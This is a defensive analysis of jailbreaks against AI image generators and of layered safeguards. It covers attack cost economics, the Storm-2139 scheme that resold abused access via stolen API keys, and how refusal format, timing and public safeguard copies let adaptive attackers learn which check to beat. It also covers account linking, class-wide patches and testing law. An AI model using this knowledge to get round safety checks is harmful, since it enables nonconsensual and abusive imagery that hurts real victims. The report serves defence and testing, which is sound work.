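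The 3,000 hours are also a total across all participants, whereas the institute measured how long its own specialists needed to succeed. Neither figure transfers directly to images, because the text tests concern dangerous knowledge, which requires accurate answers to many questions, while someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one picture.

### What makes an attack worthwhile

A successful method is worth much more if the attacker can use it again. Suppose that finding one costs F, that each picture then costs c to make and is worth v to the attacker, and that the attacker gets N pictures before the provider fixes the weakness. The attack pays if

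N × (v − c) > F

Take F as $1,000 of skilled labour and c as $3.70, the price of 92 calls at 4 cents each.

| Pictures before the fix | Cost per picture |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,004 |
| 10 | $104 |
| 100 | $14 |
| 1,000 | $5 |

If a provider fixes the weakness after the attacker has made ten pictures instead of 1,000, each picture costs the attacker about 20 times as much. A patch that blocks only one wording has much less effect, because the attacker can often find another wording for far less than the original $1,000.

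Suspending accounts raises c. In the earlier example with a limit of ten blocks, an account lasted about 46 attempts on average. If that held here, an attacker who needed 92 calls would use up two accounts per picture. At $20 an account, that adds $40, more than ten times the price of the calls. If new accounts are free, the attacker loses only the time needed to open another.

The value v depends on the attacker. A seller may earn little from each picture and needs to make thousands, so fixing the jailbreak quickly can ruin the business. A casual abuser may care intensely about one picture of one victim, and a fix made after that picture exists comes too late. This person will rarely spend $1,000 looking for a method but may not have to, because F is close to zero for anyone who copies a working one.

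Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use a similar argument to explain why most internet users escape harm each year even though many have poor security. An attacker with one target can be expected to find and use its weakest point, as security analysts often assume, but someone who attacks a million people has to profit on average across all of them. An attack can therefore work in particular cases and still never become common. For example, guessing a password from the name of a person's dog might open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than the accounts would yield.

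Their argument fits organised sellers of images well. It helps explain why few people exploit a generator's weaknesses even when specialists could find many. It fits less well for people motivated by spite or curiosity, who don't need to make a profit and may enjoy the search. Automation also weakens the argument by making it easier to try a method on many targets.

### Selling access to someone else's account

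By reselling access, a small skilled group can do the work of an attack for many unskilled customers. Microsoft has taken one such group, which it calls Storm-2139, to court. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) accuses the group of altering AI services, reselling access to them, and giving buyers detailed instructions for making prohibited pictures. These included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

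According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the alleged scheme relied on stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software, and on tools for getting round technical protections. Theft changes the costs described above because the customer whose key was stolen pays for the generation, and if the account is suspended, the thief needs another stolen key.

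Microsoft divides the Storm-2139 network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. The providers offered different levels of service at different prices, according to Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI*. Paying customers did not need any skill in jailbreaking.

Microsoft filed its case in a Virginia federal court in December 2024 and later amended it to name four alleged developers, in Iran, England, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* reports that two more developers were in the United States. Microsoft also alleges that ten other people used the tools to make images that broke its terms.

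Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on trademark law and on laws against computer intrusion and against circumventing technical protection of copyrighted works. None of these requires the court to decide whether a particular picture was illegal, so a provider can sue over the intrusion even where the law on synthetic images is unsettled.

These are allegations in a civil case, and a judgment may be hard to enforce against someone in Iran. A lawsuit can still raise a seller's costs. Sellers leave evidence that a solitary user wouldn't, because they have to advertise, take payment and support customers. Naming members of a network may also make its customers trust it less.

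### Do safeguards only move abusers elsewhere?

Critics of hosted safeguards can point out that people who are refused can use another model. Yang and colleagues' open-weight editor, which refused nothing, cost less than half as much per picture as Alibaba's hosted service. Anyone who can set up such a model can edit images without safeguards and without paying more.

Many people no longer need even that skill. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times. Nudification sites are even easier to use, because the customer only uploads a photograph. In July 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined 85 of these sites and found that together they averaged 18.5 million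 visitors a month. It estimated that they might earn up to $36 million a year.

The objection that strict checks only push attackers to open-weight models is largely right for organised groups and determined individuals. If a seller can adapt such a model once and use it indefinitely, strict checks on ChatGPT will change where the pictures come from but may not reduce their number. The seller also gains by switching, because no provider can close their account or fix a weakness in their private copy.

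The objection is much weaker for people who act on impulse. Nudification sites had been available for years when X let users edit photographs by replying to a post, yet the number of images Grok's account posted then rose 14-fold. Nobody has shown how many of the people responsible would otherwise have used another tool, but a rise that large is hard to explain by switching alone, which suggests that ease of use mattered. When X limited the feature to paying users, the number of images fell sharply, although unguarded alternatives were still easy to find.

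Even Indicator's highest revenue estimate comes to only about 16 cents per monthly visitor, which suggests that most visitors leave without paying. A small price or a few extra steps may stop many of them.

The harm depends on how widely a picture spreads as well as how easy it is to make. Grok published its edits where the victim and the victim's acquaintances could see them, while someone who makes a picture at home still has to distribute it. Moving abusers to specialised services also lets authorities act through the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that those services depend on. A business that exists to undress people in photographs can't claim that misuse was accidental, and the new British and European bans apply to such services directly.

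The benefit of a hosted model's safeguard falls in proportion to the share of refused users who get an equivalent picture from another tool. If 30% of them do, the refusals still prevent 70% of the pictures. The true share is unknown, but it is probably low for curious users and close to 100% for commercial sellers.

Over-refusal can also displace legitimate users. An artist or small business that is repeatedly blocked by mistake has good reason to switch to an open-weight model, where none of the provider's checks apply. Each customer who switches also adds to the demand for unguarded tools that are easier to use, which abusers can use as well.

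## What makes layered checks hold longer?

A provider can make its safeguard stack harder for attackers to learn from, though it can't stop refused users from switching to another model. An adaptive attacker needs feedback from failed attempts and enough time to use it. The measures in the table limit that feedback or time, or reduce what the attacker can gain. The evidence for them is uneven, and some of it comes only from text models.

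| Measure | How it hinders an adaptive attacker | Where researchers or providers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that differ | A change that gets past one check may not help with the next | Image generators, mostly with fixed prompts; text models |
| Refusals that look alike | The attacker can't tell which layer to work on | Text models, indirectly |
| Private safeguard models | The attacker has no copy to practise on | Text models, indirectly |
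| Linking attempts | Each failure counts against the user | Image providers use it but have published no test |
| Fast repair of whole classes | A working method stops paying sooner | Providers use it; no controlled test |
| Safe pictures for bad requests | Fewer prohibited pictures exist for the checks to miss | Image generators, with fixed prompts |

### Checks that differ

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the prompt check and the output check each stopped many of the pictures that the other missed. But the test used prompts fixed in advance, and attacks designed to beat several layers at once have succeeded against image generators. Using different checks therefore slows an adaptive attacker but doesn't guarantee protection.

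A provider can also vary how its checks learn the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that apply a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than these policy-reading models. The two kinds might work well together, because a classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down. However, the report gives only average scores, which don't show whether the two kinds miss the same cases.

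Besides any extra over-refusal, the price is maintenance, because the provider has to build every rule change into both checks.

### Refusals that look alike

Suppose a request has to pass three checks, and each change the attacker makes has a one-in-ten chance of getting past any one check. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, getting past all three takes about 1,000 attempts on average. If every refusal shows which check caused it, and the changes don't interfere with one another, the attacker can get past the checks one at a time in about 30 attempts. In practice, changes do interfere with one another, so the gap is probably smaller.

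McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, recommend giving all refusals the same format and response time, so that attackers can't tell which layer blocked them. Their attack on a text model's safeguards succeeded 71% of the time, but it depended on knowing which component had blocked each failed attempt. When they developed the attack on one system and used it on another that gave no such feedback, it succeeded 33% of the time. The attacker in the second test also had no chance to practise on the target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the layer.

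Even when refusals are worded identically, their timing can reveal which layer refused. A small prompt classifier can refuse a request in 18 milliseconds, while an output check can't act until the picture exists, several seconds later. To hide the difference, the provider can delay early refusals or run every layer on every request, even after one has flagged it.

Running every layer also records each one's decision, which helps the provider measure how much their failures overlap. It costs little if refusals are rare. If the provider received 4 billion requests a week and the prompt check refused one in 1,000, the provider would make 4 million pictures a week that nobody sees. At 1.1 cents each, the lowest price that Yang and colleagues paid, they would cost about $44,000. More seriously, the provider would be making prohibited pictures on purpose. For sexual images of minors, that could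 be a crime, so a delay is the better choice there.

A provider can tell users which rule a request seemed to break, such as the one on real people's likenesses, without revealing which layer blocked it. To do this, it must send refusals in the same format and after the same delay whichever layer acted. Honest users mainly need to know the rule so they can object to a mistaken block, while attackers gain most from knowing the layer. Naming the rule still gives attackers some information, since a label of "sexual content" on a disguised request shows that the disguise failed. That seems a small loss compared with leaving honest users to guess, although a provider might reasonably give less detail for its most dangerous categories.

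Appeals reveal less to attackers than detailed refusals do. A person can review the whole record and reply hours later, and the provider can limit how many appeals each account makes, so appeals are of little use to software that needs quick answers. Reviewing them takes a lot of staff time, but each successful appeal gives the provider an example of a harmless request that it blocked. Businesses that build on a generator may need more detail than appeals provide. A provider could offer it to customers whose identity it has verified, but an attacker could steal one of their accounts.

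### Keeping safeguard models private

Anyone with a copy of a safeguard model can test requests against it indefinitely without the provider seeing the failures. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers strictly separate the models they use as filters from those available to the public. Their 33% result supports this by showing that practice on a similar system can partly replace access to the real one. The evidence for image generators is thinner, because Kharlapenko and colleagues borrowed prompts from a team that had not practised on copies of the safeguards those prompts later faced.

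The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open-weight and grew out of OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. On one of OpenAI's moderation tests, the larger public model scored 82.9% and the internal one 82.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The models probably miss some of the same cases because of their common origin, though similar scores don't prove this.

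A small developer that uses the public model unchanged is more exposed, because an attacker can practise on the same weights. To reduce this risk, the developer can keep its written policy secret, train the model further on its own examples, or add a different check.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't look for flaws in a private safeguard, and if everyone kept their safeguards secret, small companies that can't afford to build their own would lose a free tool. A leak could also suddenly end the benefit of secrecy, so layered checks should be strong enough to work even after their details leak.

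### Linking attempts to a person

A single refusal barely hinders an attacker unless the provider keeps track of who was refused. This is hard when people reach a generator through another company's app, because all of the app's requests arrive under one developer's account and the provider can't easily tell one persistent user from a thousand casual ones. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers recommends sending a stable identifier for each end user with requests to make or edit images, which the developer hashes to protect the user's privacy.

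Since November 2026, when a user tries to obtain sexual images of minors, ChatGPT has interrupted with a warning that also points the user to specialist help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer pauses, account closure and a report to the authorities.

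Similar pauses could slow attacks on other rules. After it had learned, White Circle's program needed about 92 calls for each successful nudity prompt on GPT-Image-2. If one call in five triggered a 24-hour pause, those calls would take at least 18 days on one account instead of a few minutes or hours. An attacker with 20 accounts could still finish in a day, so the provider also has to recognise people who come back. OpenAI watches for banned users who open new accounts. In Britain, Ofcom plans to require services to ban users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material and stop them returning. The duty is expected to apply from early 2027 if Parliament approves, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

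Recognising people across accounts means collecting more information about everyone, including users who have done nothing wrong. Wrongly suspending someone also does more harm than wrongly blocking one request, because they lose the whole service. No provider seems to have published how much linking attempts reduces the number of prohibited pictures, or how many of the people suspended as a result are innocent.

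### Repairing a whole class quickly

Mindgard's work with ChatGPT showed that blocking one request can leave its variants working. A check that works from a written policy is well suited to broader fixes, because one new paragraph in the policy can cover the whole class of requests. Help Net Security reports that Safety Reasoner lets OpenAI update its rules in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, and that new models often launch with stricter policies.

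OpenAI acknowledges that its public policy-reading models can take a lot of time and computing power. A sensible provider might amend the written policy on the day a new kind of jailbreak is reported, collect examples of it, and retrain the faster classifier later. It should also test each new policy paragraph on a large set of harmless requests before using it, since a rule written in a hurry can easily block too much.

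No published experiment shows how much longer an image generator resists jailbreaks when its provider repairs classes of jailbreak requests this way. To find out, a provider could give testers a newly repaired system and record how many attempts they need to find another request of the same class that succeeds.

### Answering with a safe picture

In OpenAI's fixed test, the share of prompts that ended in an acceptable picture rose from 75.2% for Images 2.0 to 77.0% for the larger Images 2.5 model and 79.4% for the smaller one, Flare. Both increases were statistically significant, but the decreases in prohibited pictures were not.

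Some of the safe pictures replaced blocks. In the hate category, the larger model's share of safe pictures rose from 82.7% to 87.7% and its share of blocks fell from 16.9% to 11.9%, but the share of prohibited pictures that got through stayed at 0.36%. Users were therefore no better protected in this category, though they may prefer a mild picture to a refusal.

A model that blocks fewer requests can help an attacker, who gets more attempts before the account is suspended. If a provider suspends accounts at the tenth block, the test figures for hate imply that an attacker has a 19% chance of succeeding before suspension on Images 2.0 and a 26% chance on the newer model. Each estimate rests on what was probably a single failure, so only the direction of the difference matters. The provider can avoid this by counting every request that its prompt check flags as prohibited toward suspension,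 even if the resulting picture is acceptable.

Returning a safe picture seems to protect less well against an attacker who adapts. Flare returned the highest share of safe pictures in OpenAI's test, but White Circle's program got prohibited nudity from Flare more easily than from Flare's predecessor. A mild picture may also give an attacker more information than a refusal would, because it shows how close the request came to succeeding.

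### Testing the whole stack

In its 2025 guidance on misuse safeguards, Britain's AI Security Institute asks developers to first state what their safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. Developers then gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough and plan how to reassess them after release. For an image generator, a requirement might be that someone with one account and a week to try can't obtain a nude picture of a named adult. A requirement this specific is much easier to test than a promise of strong protection.

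The testers should know how the stack works. McKenzie and colleagues argue that only attacks designed for several layers can show how secure a layered system is. The provider can also give testers copies of its checks and tell them which layer blocked each attempt, although the public will get neither. If the stack still holds, its security doesn't depend on keeping these details secret. Repeating the test without this help would measure how much protection uniform refusals and private models add, which nobody has yet done for an image generator.

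A test report should state how many attempts, how much time and how many accounts the attacker had. Luo and Han fixed the number of attempts for each group of attacks on text models and allowed plain harmful requests the same number for comparison. Their results for plain requests show how much the number of attempts can matter. The table shows, for Vicuna (an early open-weight chat model) and for GPT-4o, the share of 100 harmful goals for which at least one attempt worked.

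| Plain attempts allowed per goal | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 11% |

A tester who stopped after five attempts would have badly underestimated what a persistent user could get from Vicuna, but would have been nearly right about GPT-4o. Repetition did little against GPT-4o, the better-protected model, so testing also requires skilled people with time to invent new approaches.

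Each layer needs to be tested both separately and together with the others. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body that the largest AI companies set up, says that separate tests find weaknesses in particular components and catch problems earlier. Testing all the layers together can reveal problems that separate tests miss, as it did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments. This combined test should cover every way users can reach the generator, because an app, a website and a developer interface may not run the same checks.

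People should then confirm the successes. The test also needs enough prompts to detect a change that matters. A tester needs about 1,100 independent prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. OpenAI seems to have used far fewer for sexual content. Reusing the same prompts on both versions can reduce the number needed, but not if the attacker is supposed to adapt.

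Retesting has to keep up with releases. OpenAI released Images 2.6 less than two months after publishing its card for Images 2.5, so a three-month test would have described a superseded model. Changes to thresholds, policies and checks can matter as much as a new generator. An automated attack that testers can rerun within days is useful even if human experts would find more, as long as the experts still test periodically.

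### Testing for images that are illegal to make

A test that succeeds in getting a model to produce sexual images of minors would normally be a crime. DIGIT, a British technology news site, explains that developers could not test whether their models would produce this material because the law prohibits creating and possessing it. Good intentions did not protect them, and any outside testers they hired would have faced the same risk.

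The British government set out to change this in November 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes additions to the Crime and Policing Bill that create a defence for testing technology, covering child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence is for "authorised persons" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). DIGIT reports that these could include technology companies and child-safety charities, who would be able to examine models before release. The bill became law on 29 April 2026.

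A defence limited to authorised testers doesn't protect anyone else, however well-meaning. The same Act may add to the legal risk for independent researchers, because its section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* could apply to someone who retrains an open-weight model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. A copy of the Act from August 2026 marked that section as not yet in force.

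American federal law also makes it a crime to produce or possess these images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. When Britain proposed its defence, the United States had no equivalent for safety testing. A federal defence to possession covers people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them, but that is little use in a test that might produce dozens. Runway, which makes image and video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests only as far as the law permits.

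Lawful tests can still show part of what makes layered checks hold longer. A provider can test its prompt check with the generator disconnected, because the check returns only a decision. Researchers can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did to test the filtering of training data.

A provider can also use lawful pictures to test separate detectors, one that estimates age and one that recognises nudity. If it flags a picture only when both respond, it will miss any picture that either detector misses. Two detectors that each catch 90% of what they look for would together catch 81% if they failed independently. Tech Policy Press warns that systems built on such signals miss abuse material that doesn't fit them. None of these substitutes shows whether the full set of safeguards would stop an adaptive attacker, so the British legal defence could be valuable if the government authorises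 enough capable testers.

### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

Dedicated classifiers avoid part of the problem because an organisation that may lawfully hold real case material can help measure them without anyone generating new images. OpenAI (2026) released one on 16 November with a model card, a document that describes how developers trained and tested a model and where it is weak. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the American reporting hotline, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the card as the first for any classifier of this kind. ROOST, which makes free safety software, added the classifier to one of its tools at launch.

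OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America reports that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right. Reviewers would have fewer images to check, but this doesn't show that the classifier finds abuse the old tool missed.

Early users reported very different results. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The other three may still have been correct flags, since a company may want stronger evidence before banning someone, but the figure is a good reason not to suspend accounts automatically. ROOST says the card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from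 precision on real traffic.

The classifier's most troubling flaw is that it protects some children less well than others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. The cause is unclear, and the tags follow American racial categories, which don't measure how people look. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other classifiers to have similar gaps, but their makers publish no comparable figures.

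The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video, which matters more now that image generators make animations. A provider could add a second classifier trained on different material. Rodriguez and colleagues think one developed with Britain's police database, for example, would probably perform differently. But the provider can't tell whether the second classifier would catch what the first misses unless someone tests both on the same images, which only a few organisations are allowed to hold. OpenAI calls in its card for shared, independent benchmarks of this kind, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate the available tools are.
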